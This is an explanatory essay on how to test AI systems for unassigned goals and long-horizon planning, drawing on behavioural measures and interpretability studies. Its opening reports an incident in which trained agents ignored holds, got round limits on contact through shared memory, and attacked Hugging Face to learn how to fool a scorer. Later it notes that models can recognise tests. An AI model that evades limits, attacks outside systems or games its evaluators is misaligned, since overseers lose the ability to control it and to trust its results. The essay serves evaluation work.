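The agents developed rules for working together, including mailboxes, owners for shared jobs, and a "hold" they could use to ask others to wait. These rules often worked, but some agents ignored holds, and one agent gave others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal. Other agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task but give the group information.

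METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to calculate their flags, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They hoped Hugging Face held clues about how to fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, so the flags would have been enough. An AI classifier found that, of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 had shown interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes the search for solutions more. In either case, nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and many had noted in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

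OpenAI also found that contact between agents often began when one left itself a note as external memory and another discovered it, so a store meant for one agent's memory broke the limit on contact as well. OpenAI wiped an earlier version of the board on 6 July while rebuilding the service, but by 8 July agents had found another way to leave messages.

Tighter caps might have helped, since OpenAI reports that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board. It also reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 22% of tasks that no model had ever solved. The models were running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. In a later test, the product's instructions and scaffold reduced attempts to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

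The incident is strong evidence that limits can fail through permitted actions. It does not show that parts that don't plan can combine into something that does, because OpenAI had already trained these models as agents. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work together, and found that the more serious forms increased during reinforcement learning. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training. It also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

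### Goals at the level of a group

When agents share a store, an assessor has to consider whether the group has a goal as well as whether each member does. Tomašev and colleagues cite the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit for the idea that a group can have motivations different from its members'. A vote shows how a group's decision can differ from what most of its members want. Suppose the battery assistant has three critics, and the rule is to book the bench if a sample will be ready in time and the bench would otherwise fill up:

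| | Sample ready in time? | Bench would fill up? | Critic's own decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 1 | Yes | Yes | Book |
| Critic 2 | Yes | No | Don't book |
| Critic 3 | No | Yes | Don't book |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Don't book |

If the scaffold counts the critics' votes on each condition separately, it books the bench even though two of the three critics would decide against it. One such booking doesn't amount to a goal, but a voting rule that regularly produced them could fill the calendar with bookings that most of the critics would reject.

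Miehling and colleagues offer a more general test, in which a system has "functional agency" if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. The message board met these conditions to some extent. Its agents assigned work to each other and shared what they had learned. When one tried to force a reset and never reported back, others warned everybody not to repeat the experiment, so the group learned from an agent that was no longer running.

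But the members were already agents, and their goals overlapped. Bengio argues that agents in such cases collaborate because they seek reward, so the group's aim may have been little more than the aims its members shared. Shared aims don't explain as easily why some agents gave up their own tasks, although training in teamwork might. The group also depended on particular members, since the attack wound down after many agents, including all of its main coordinators, stopped early on 12 July.

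Tomašev and colleagues focus more on what a group can do. Their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis is that human-level general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They support this with the economics of specialised agents and with examples such as preparing a financial report, where one agent finds documents, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them and a fourth coordinates the work. Their argument shows convincingly that a group can do a job none of its members can do alone, but how capable such groups can become is still conjecture.

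*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) notes that every agent could pass its own audit while the group has abilities that none of the audits captured, and that monitoring pairs of agents leaves the same gap. With 1,200 agents there are 719,400 pairs, and checking them all could still miss a plan divided among twenty agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest monitoring the whole network for tasks that no member could do alone and for clusters of agents that keep exchanging a lot of information.

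### Changes that call for a new review

A limit that held during an assessment can fail after an update. OpenAI warns that several apparently unrelated changes can combine over days or weeks into a security gap. A developer should therefore agree in advance which changes will trigger a new review:

- **A new place to keep information.** This includes a shared folder, a longer retention period and a different way of writing summaries.
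- **A new tool, or a new function in an old one.** The package service was on the list of permitted tools for its intended use, so reviewers need to check what a tool can do as well as what it is for.
- **More room to work.** A higher cap, a larger reasoning budget or more copies can all extend a project, and so can longer steps.
- **A different model, or further training of the same one.** The new version may find uses for a permission that the old version never tried.
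- **A new scaffold or coordinator.** Tomašev and colleagues warn that a better way of dividing up tasks could suddenly make a network of agents much more capable, even if the agents stay the same.
- **Less human checking.** If the chemists start approving steps automatically, the system has changed even if its code has not.

Unexpected behaviour should also trigger a review, even if it has done no harm. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert linked the alert to a message board but advised that the test did not need to stop. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later.

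Any list of changes that trigger a review can miss small ones, so some reviews should happen on fixed dates. Tomašev and colleagues recommend recertifying agents periodically, and OpenAI recommends having AI agents continually try to break the limits. A modest version for the battery lab would be to repeat the code-word test every month and after every update, and to check that stopping a run also stops every job it started.

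## Testing behaviour for goals and long horizons

The code-word test can show that a limit holds, but not what a system does within it. To find that out, an assessor has to run the system and record its behaviour. The earlier checks suggest what to look for, such as the battery assistant hoarding benches.

### A test plan in five steps

1. Name the candidate goals. For the battery assistant, these might be finding an additive (the assigned goal), holding the test bench, spending the whole budget and winning the chemists' approval. Each needs an outcome that someone can measure, such as hours of bench time held.
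2. Test the components alone. An assessor can show the scorer pairs of steps that differ only in whether they book the bench. If it prefers the booking even when no sample is ready, the bias was there before anyone connected the parts.
3. Test the assembled system in the same situations, with the memory, tools and scaffold that the lab will actually use.
4. Change the environment. The lab might cap the bookings or cancel the ageing tests, then see whether the assistant stops, carries on regardless or finds another route.
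5. Remove the memory or the search and test again, to find out which part the behaviour depends on.

For the last step, suppose the assistant makes this many needless bookings in 100 runs:

| | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Searching three experiments ahead | 40 | 12 |
| Choosing one experiment at a time | 35 | 10 |

Most of the bookings depend on the memory, so the lab should look there first for old subgoals. The ten bookings that remain without it probably come from the scorer. Removing the search made little difference, but that doesn't prove the assistant lacks foresight, since AlphaGo Zero's network still played strongly without its search. After each removal, the assessor should also check how well the assistant still finds additives, since a drop in bookings may only mean that it has stopped working.

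### How much a goal helps to predict behaviour

Dennett held that treating something as having a goal is worthwhile when doing so helps predict its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

The calculation starts with a candidate goal U, which gives each outcome a value. It then imagines a family of agents that pursue U with different amounts of skill and are otherwise as random as possible, which is what "maximum entropy" means. For a single choice, an agent in this family picks option d in situation s with probability

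π<sub>β</sub>(d | s) ∝ exp(β × expected value of U after choosing d)

At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost always picks the best option. The score comes from the β that best predicts the real system, compared with guessing at random among the k options:

MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[log π<sub>β</sub>(d | s) − log(1/k)]

Here π is the real system's rule for choosing, and E<sub>π</sub> is the average over the choices it makes. For a series of choices, the terms are added together.

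In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and can go left or right. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, because e<sup>ln 2</sup> = 2, e<sup>−ln 2</sup> = 0.5, and 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum with two options, and one that chooses at random scores 0.

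The score measures evidence. Ten choices by the 80% mouse add up to about 1.9, so a typical record of ten choices is about seven times as probable for a cheese-seeking mouse as for a random one. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable, so an assessor has to check which way the system is steering.

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. It also fell when they widened the goal from one square to as many as four, even though the agent still played perfectly, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it. Similarly, if the battery assistant holds the bench in a week when nobody else wants it, that is very little evidence of a goal, so the lab should test it in a busy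 week.

If nobody knows what the goal might be, the calculation can search a whole class of goals for the one that predicts best. This is much less reliable, for several reasons:

- The result depends on which outcomes the assessor includes. If nobody thinks to record bench hours, a bench-hoarder could get a misleadingly low score.
- Any perfectly consistent system gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. The outcomes therefore have to be something other than the system's own actions. For a language model, they can't be the text it writes.
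- The search can settle on a goal that isn't the best available, so in general it gives only a lower bound.
- The score covers only the situations in which the assessor observed the system. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different situations.

The calculation also requires trying many ways of behaving in the system's environment, which may be impractical for anything much larger than a grid. An assessor can still use the idea by writing down how the system would behave if it had each candidate goal and checking which predictions come true.

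A score from ordinary operation can't distinguish a goal from a habit. An assistant that books the bench every morning out of habit gets the same score as one that wants the bench, because both make the same choices. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might distinguish real goals from apparent ones.

### Whether a model uses the abilities it has

When a system fails to reach a goal, it may be incapable of reaching it, or it may not be trying very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated these by comparing a model's result with the best it could have achieved using its own abilities:

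GD = (R − R<sub>0</sub>) / (R* − R<sub>0</sub>)

R is the model's average result, R<sub>0</sub> is the result of acting at random, and R* is the predicted result if the model used its abilities fully. Suppose random choices produce a 15 cm tower, the model builds a 17 cm tower, and it could have reached 18 cm given how accurately it can measure blocks. Its score is 2/3. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by making full use of them.

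The researchers used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. Each measurement had a random error of about 10%, and the models were told that they could measure again to get a better estimate. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Another was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model had to build those towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong and random passages from Wikipedia interrupted a fifth of the updates. The last task combined all of this.

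The researchers estimated R* by testing each ability separately, such as measuring a block or following a building plan, and then simulating how well a model with those abilities would do if it used them fully. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks (three, four or five).

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really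 go for it", its results improved but remained well below what its abilities allowed.

The scores are out of date. The models are from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out models that reason at length because these often made up the environment's replies. The comparison between testing abilities alone and testing them together is still useful because it shows that a model may do less inside a system than its separate tests suggest. The battery assistant, by contrast, does something that none of its parts does alone.

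Everitt and colleagues measured only how hard a model pursued the goal in its prompt. A model with a low score might be pursuing something else, such as the short answers its training rewarded. A low score therefore doesn't support claim B, that the system pursues no unassigned goal.

An assessor could apply the same formula to an outcome nobody asked for. Suppose that, after the last sample is finished, the assistant would hold the bench for 10 hours a week if it chose at random, could hold it for at most 50, and actually holds it for 42. Its score for holding the bench is (42 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 0.8, which would be hard to explain as an accident.

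### Mazes with a useless key

Arghal and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through mazes one square at a time, with the whole maze visible as text. They generated 300 mazes of five sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times in each. The model chose a best move less often in larger and denser mazes.

They then changed the mazes without making them harder, by rotating or reflecting them or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference, which is good evidence that the model was responding to the task and not to a quirk of the layout.

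Other mazes contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the key had no use, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which passed the key, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of those runs, compared with 75.5% in matching mazes without a key, a difference that could be due to chance.

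Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Nobody had asked it to collect useless keys, so this is a small example of training causing behaviour that departs from the assigned goal. Before calling this an unassigned goal, one would want to see the model find another route to the key when the first is blocked.

The researchers also used probes to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activations. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves. Still, many apparent lapses in pursuing the goal may have been mistakes about where things were. An assessor who sees the battery assistant book the bench for a cancelled test should likewise check whether it had received the cancellation.

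### Separating habits from goals

Psychologists have two standard tests for whether an animal is pursuing an outcome or repeating a habit. In the devaluation test, they make the outcome worthless. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes how an animal might learn to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it have as much of one reward as it wants. If the animal eats its fill of pellets and then presses the lever less, it was pressing to get pellets. If it presses as much as before, it probably has a habit.

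The animal receives no rewards during the test. Otherwise, it could press the lever, find the pellet unappealing and learn to stop. Stopping for that reason would not show that it had the outcome in mind when it pressed. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice spent 45 minutes before each test drinking either the flavour they had worked for or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had worked for.

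The other test, contingency degradation, breaks the link between action and outcome by delivering pellets whether or not the animal presses the lever. An animal that was pressing to get pellets no longer has that reason to press, so it presses less.

Long training can make behaviour less flexible. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes rats that stopped pressing for a devalued reward after moderate training but continued after extensive training. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) reports a similar pattern in an artificial agent. The longer the agent had earned rewards for an action, the more slowly it gave up the action after researchers broke the link between the action and the reward. But extensive training doesn't always have this effect. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* notes that actions in many devaluation studies stayed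 sensitive to the value of their outcome.

Together, the two tests could separate three explanations for the battery assistant's bookings:

| Why the assistant books | The lab cancels the search for an additive | Every project gets equal bench time, whatever it books |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Keeps booking | Keeps booking |
| To find an additive | Stops | Stops |
| To hold the bench for its own sake | Keeps booking | Stops |

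Only the last row describes an unassigned goal. A habit could also fill the calendar, but a cap on bookings should contain it. A system that pursues bench time may look for a way around the cap.

The animal research also shows how these tests can go wrong. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that if an experimenter doesn't reduce the outcome's value enough, actions aimed at a goal will look like habits. A lab testing the assistant should make the cancellation unambiguous and confirm that it reached the component that makes the bookings.

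Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that these tests can confirm that an action is goal-directed, but there is no established test for confirming a habit. An animal might keep pressing for a reason other than habit. They therefore also checked whether rats' responses followed the particular signals that had accompanied those responses in training. The lab could similarly check whether a phrase such as "new sample" triggers a booking whatever else the record contains.

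The contingency test has a further weakness, at least in people. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues found that it failed to detect habit induction (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, 2025). If the assistant stops booking in the case shown in the table's right-hand column, that is fairly good evidence of a goal, but if it continues, the lab learns less.

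### How long a task the system can finish

The best-known measure of performance on long tasks is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person takes to do it. METR mostly uses software tasks that a program can score, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve relating success rate to task length.

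Suppose that each doubling of task length halves a model's odds of success. If its 50% horizon is 12 hours, its chance of success is 80% on a three-hour task (odds of 4 to 1) and 20% on a 48-hour task (odds of 1 to 4). Because the model can succeed at tasks longer than its 50% horizon, a developer can't use that horizon to support claim C, that the system cannot plan beyond a stated horizon.

The estimates have also become very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, but Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper limit was difficult to find because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks. METR (2026) had just expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. In May, when it added an early result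 for Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new set of tasks. The additions included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models still did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the results useful.

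Results from ordinary work also vary a lot with the type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. But the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. A lab should therefore measure its own system on its own kind of work. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) offers a suitable design, which keeps the models the same and lengthens the task in a controlled environment.

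Staying on course over a long job is a different ability from solving hard problems. Chen and colleagues use "coherence" for actions that stay consistent with one developing picture of the goal and the plan. Vending-Bench, published by the company Andon Labs in 2025, tests this by having an agent run a simulated vending machine. Each step is easy, such as ordering stock, setting a price or paying a small daily fee, but a run can involve more than 20 million tokens of text. The best models of the time made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that failed, for example because it misread a delivery date and never recovered.

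In a 2025 study, Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested whether agents drift from a goal given in their instructions when they are later exposed to competing objectives. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the text, which resembles a habit more than a new goal.

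An assessor can learn more from where the drifting runs end up. If 20 runs of the battery assistant drift into 15 different activities, the assistant is probably losing track of the task. If 18 of the 20 runs end with the assistant booking the bench, the lab has a candidate goal to test.

Completing a long task shows that a system can plan, or at least keep correcting its course, for that long. It doesn't show that the system has a goal nobody assigned, because the tester assigned the task's goal. Failing the task doesn't rule out such a goal either, because the system may have been working towards something else.

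METR's time horizon also differs from the horizon in claim C, because it measures how difficult a task is, not how far ahead the agent looks. An agent might complete a 12-hour task through a long series of short plans, while a decision that takes a chemist in the battery lab five minutes may depend on a result three months away.

A more direct test is to move a consequence further away until it stops making a difference. In the earlier example, calibrating the bench led to a gain of 10 three steps later. The assessor can add required steps in between and run two versions, one with the gain and one without it:

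| Steps until the gain | Calibrates first, with the gain | Calibrates first, without the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 20 | 60% | 5% |
| 40 | 6% | 5% |

In these invented results, a gain 20 steps away clearly influences the choice, and one 40 steps away has little or no effect. But a gain 40 steps away might still influence the choice if it were 1,000 or if the prompt were better, so the test can disprove a claimed limit more easily than it can establish one.

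When a consequence is too distant to wait for, testers can sometimes measure a nearer outcome instead. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's actions can affect a later outcome only through a nearer one, its MEG score for the nearer outcome is at least as high as for the later one. So if the assistant can influence next year's results only through next month's bench calendar, any steering towards those results should also show up as steering of the calendar.

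### Whether the goal is in the observer's description

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well the observer's chosen model fits the system.

In some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, all the available options have the same value. There may be no cheese in the maze, or a stone may "want" cheese but be unable to move, or a mouse may be bound to fall into a black hole whichever way it goes. Acting at random is then also the best strategy, and the formula predicts random choice at every β and gives a score of 0. They object that 0 is also the highest possible score in such a case, but this does little harm if the assessor reads 0 as "no evidence".

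Their point about granularity is stronger. Any finite set of tests will leave several descriptions of the goal that fit the results equally well. The mouse might want cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese today. The battery assistant might be trying to hold the bench, to hold it for this project, or to keep other projects off it.

If two descriptions predict different behaviour in some situation, the lab can try to create that situation and see what happens. For example, it could offer the assistant a second, identical bench. An assistant that only wants enough bench time should release one bench, while an assistant that wants to keep others out should hold both. The assessor can then report the behaviour itself without having to find the one true description, for instance that the assistant kept booking after the project ended in 31 of 40 runs and found a way round the cap in 22. Those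 counts don't depend on anyone's view of what a goal is, although the choice of what to count does.

Rajcic and Søgaard also note that the standard calculation assumes a single agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other does, and the calculation quickly becomes too large as the number of decisions grows. Other projects compete for the test bench in the same way. The lab can avoid most of the calculation by using a simulated calendar in which the other projects follow fixed rules, but the results may not apply to real colleagues, who would react to the system's choices.

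### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose the lab runs 300 trials and sees no needless booking. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably open, at 95% confidence:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be 1%. If the lab then uses the assistant 2,000 times a year, it could see 20 cases in that year. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials.

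The limit is higher if the trials are not independent. METR found that, on tasks close to its time horizon, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the battery assistant is that consistent, running ten situations 30 times each is closer to ten independent trials than to 300, and the assistant could still misbehave in about a quarter of situations. The limit also rises if the assessor misses some cases. If a monitor detects only half of the needless bookings, the limit doubles to about 6/n.

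More trials don't help if the system behaves differently in tests. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with unwanted goals might behave well in a test, or fail it on purpose, because doing so serves those goals. A model may also have learned to respond differently to text that looks like an exam, without any intent to deceive. In 2025, Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. By July 2026, the agents in OpenAI's test were trying to work out how the scorer would judge them.

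If the battery assistant recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, only 30 of the 300 trials count, and the limit rises from 1% to about 10%. Nobody knows the real percentage for a given system, so the lab can't correct for it with confidence. The lab can make its tests harder to recognise by building them from its own past projects and leaving in the original names, untidy notes and half-finished jobs.

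The lab should also compare test results with records of ordinary use. Suppose it finds five needless bookings in 500 ordinary runs and none in 500 tests. If the true rate were the same in both, all five would fall among the ordinary runs only about one time in 32.

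## Looking inside a model for plans

A system can pass hundreds of tests while forming a plan it never has occasion to carry out. A lab with access to the model's weights can look for the plan inside the model. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Latent planning happens in these activations and doesn't appear in anything the model writes.

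### Reading information and testing its use

Suppose the lab records the battery assistant's activations at the start of 1,000 runs and notes which runs included a booking five steps later. It can then train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe also predicts the bookings in new runs, the activations contain information about the future. Arghal and colleagues used probes in a similar way to reconstruct mazes.

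That information doesn't have to be part of a plan. If the assistant always makes a booking after reading the words "new sample", the probe may only be detecting those words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes the even numbers in order. A probe could predict many of the later numbers, but writing them takes no planning. A probe can also do some of the calculation itself, so researchers usually train a second probe on the raw input or on an untrained network and compare the two.

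To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change its activations and see what happens to the output. Ablation sets some activations to zero. Steering adds a chosen pattern, such as the average difference between activations in runs with a booking and runs without one. Patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. These interventions also need controls, because almost any large disturbance will change what a network does.

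Hanna and Ameisen say that a model is planning only if something inside it represents a later word or idea and meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce that word or idea later.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares for it.

A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" when it reaches the word "Texas". If ablating that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", the model is planning forward. But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so it is probably not planning backward. For the battery assistant, backward planning might mean asking for a larger booking allowance now because of a booking it will make in five steps.

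### A box-pushing agent

The clearest evidence of a learned planner comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that played on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes. Its designers gave it no world model, which is what "model-free" means, and no search procedure. Its three-layer network ran three times before each move and learned from reward over 250 million steps.

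The researchers guessed that the agent would store a plan square by square. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

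Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles the agent began with an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before it moved, the probes' predictions became more accurate during those steps, as one would expect if the agent was still improving its plan.

For the interventions, the researchers built 200 puzzles with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally took the short one. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction where the long route began. They counted a success when the agent solved the puzzle by the long route:

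| Layer changed | Agent took the long route | Same, with random patterns | Box took the long route | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The patterns from the probes worked much better than the random patterns, but the random ones still worked surprisingly often, which shows why the control matters. The plan also appeared around the point in training when the agent began to solve more puzzles if given extra time.

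In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed the internals of another agent of the same design and found that they could read its plan without a probe. The network's memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, or channels, and 59 of them held parts of the route. In a typical route channel, a high number on a square meant that a box there would later move right. Some of these channels predicted moves more than ten steps away. When the researchers erased what the 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference wasn't just due to the number of channels.

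The weights connecting these channels extend a route one square at a time, in the direction a push would move the box, so they contain part of a world model that nobody built in. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a route and erase it, which allows an alternative to take over. The researchers understood this mechanism well enough to alter it. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 puzzle when they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4.

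The same work also shows how a probe can mislead. The researchers succeeded in redirecting the agent's own movements in 53.2% of attempts when they changed the channels, but in 20.7% when they used the probe's pattern. The probe had given weight to channels that merely tended to be active alongside the ones that mattered.

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the agent as a real example of an inner optimiser, the kind of learned search that Hubinger and colleagues had analysed in theory. The agent optimises something slightly different from its reward. Training subtracted 0.1 from the agent's reward for every step, but the numbers in the route channels don't encode a route's length. The agent tends to choose short routes only because they connect first. This difference is harmless in Sokoban, and the researchers used it to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

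A designer can't establish claim C, that the system cannot plan beyond a stated horizon, just by leaving out the planner. An assessor who marked every loop on a diagram of this system would find only a small network that runs three times per move and keeps its memory between moves.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined Leela Chess Zero, a program that works much like AlphaZero. They removed its tree search, leaving only the network, which processes a position once and scores every legal move. The network alone still has a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess.

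Strong play could come from recognising patterns in the current position, so the researchers looked for puzzles that would be difficult to solve that way. They kept about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles, all of which the network solved and a weaker network did not. Each had one best line of play. They numbered the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move as moves one, two and three.

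Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that affected Leela's choice a lot and the weaker network's choice very little. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle, excluding the first move's square and the altered square, lowered the log-odds by an average of 0.55, which would take 50% to only 37%.

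Part of the network carried this information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. The network has about 1.5 million numbers that control how much one square draws on another. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting just one of them to zero lowered the correct move's probability by at least as much as a drop from 50% to 18%. A probe also identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

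This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but it covers only difficult positions selected for the purpose. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines of play. It is also weaker evidence than the Sokoban result that planning can arise by itself, because Leela's network, much like AlphaGo Zero's, learned to look ahead by copying moves that an earlier version chose with tree search, which is itself a planning method.

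*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move seems near the limit, since a probe could identify it only slightly better than chance. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines of play. Disturbing the squares used in one line often made the network choose the other, so it appears to consider alternatives.

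A network that finds a good plan may still not follow it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded a move from each of Leela's intermediate layers. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the right move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles led to checkmate. The look-ahead worked much as it did in solved puzzles, but the last layers shifted the output toward safer moves, and the right move usually involved a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safer moves, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

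An assessor could therefore find a plan that never affects what the system does. More worryingly, a behavioural test could miss an ability that the system would show after a modest change to the model.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writes one token at a time, so any plan for the rest of a line must be in its activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a line that rhymed with it. The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

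The researchers used a tool that separates activations into features, which are patterns that each respond to roughly one idea. Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model often ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the earlier words to fit, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also insert "green", which doesn't rhyme, and get a line that ended in that word.

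This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, since the chosen word affected both the ending and the words leading up to it. But the evidence is a few examples from a model whose weights are private, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment.

Hanna and Ameisen also looked for plans in five models from the open Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They began with a very short plan. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if it is going to write "accountant" next and "a" if it is going to write "bookkeeper". The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, in more than 80% of cases.

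The researchers found features inside the models that represented the planned word and were active before the models wrote "a" or "an". Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" when it was correct. Making them five times as strong often corrected models that had chosen the wrong article, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The changes had almost no effect when "a" was correct, presumably because the models write "a" by default.

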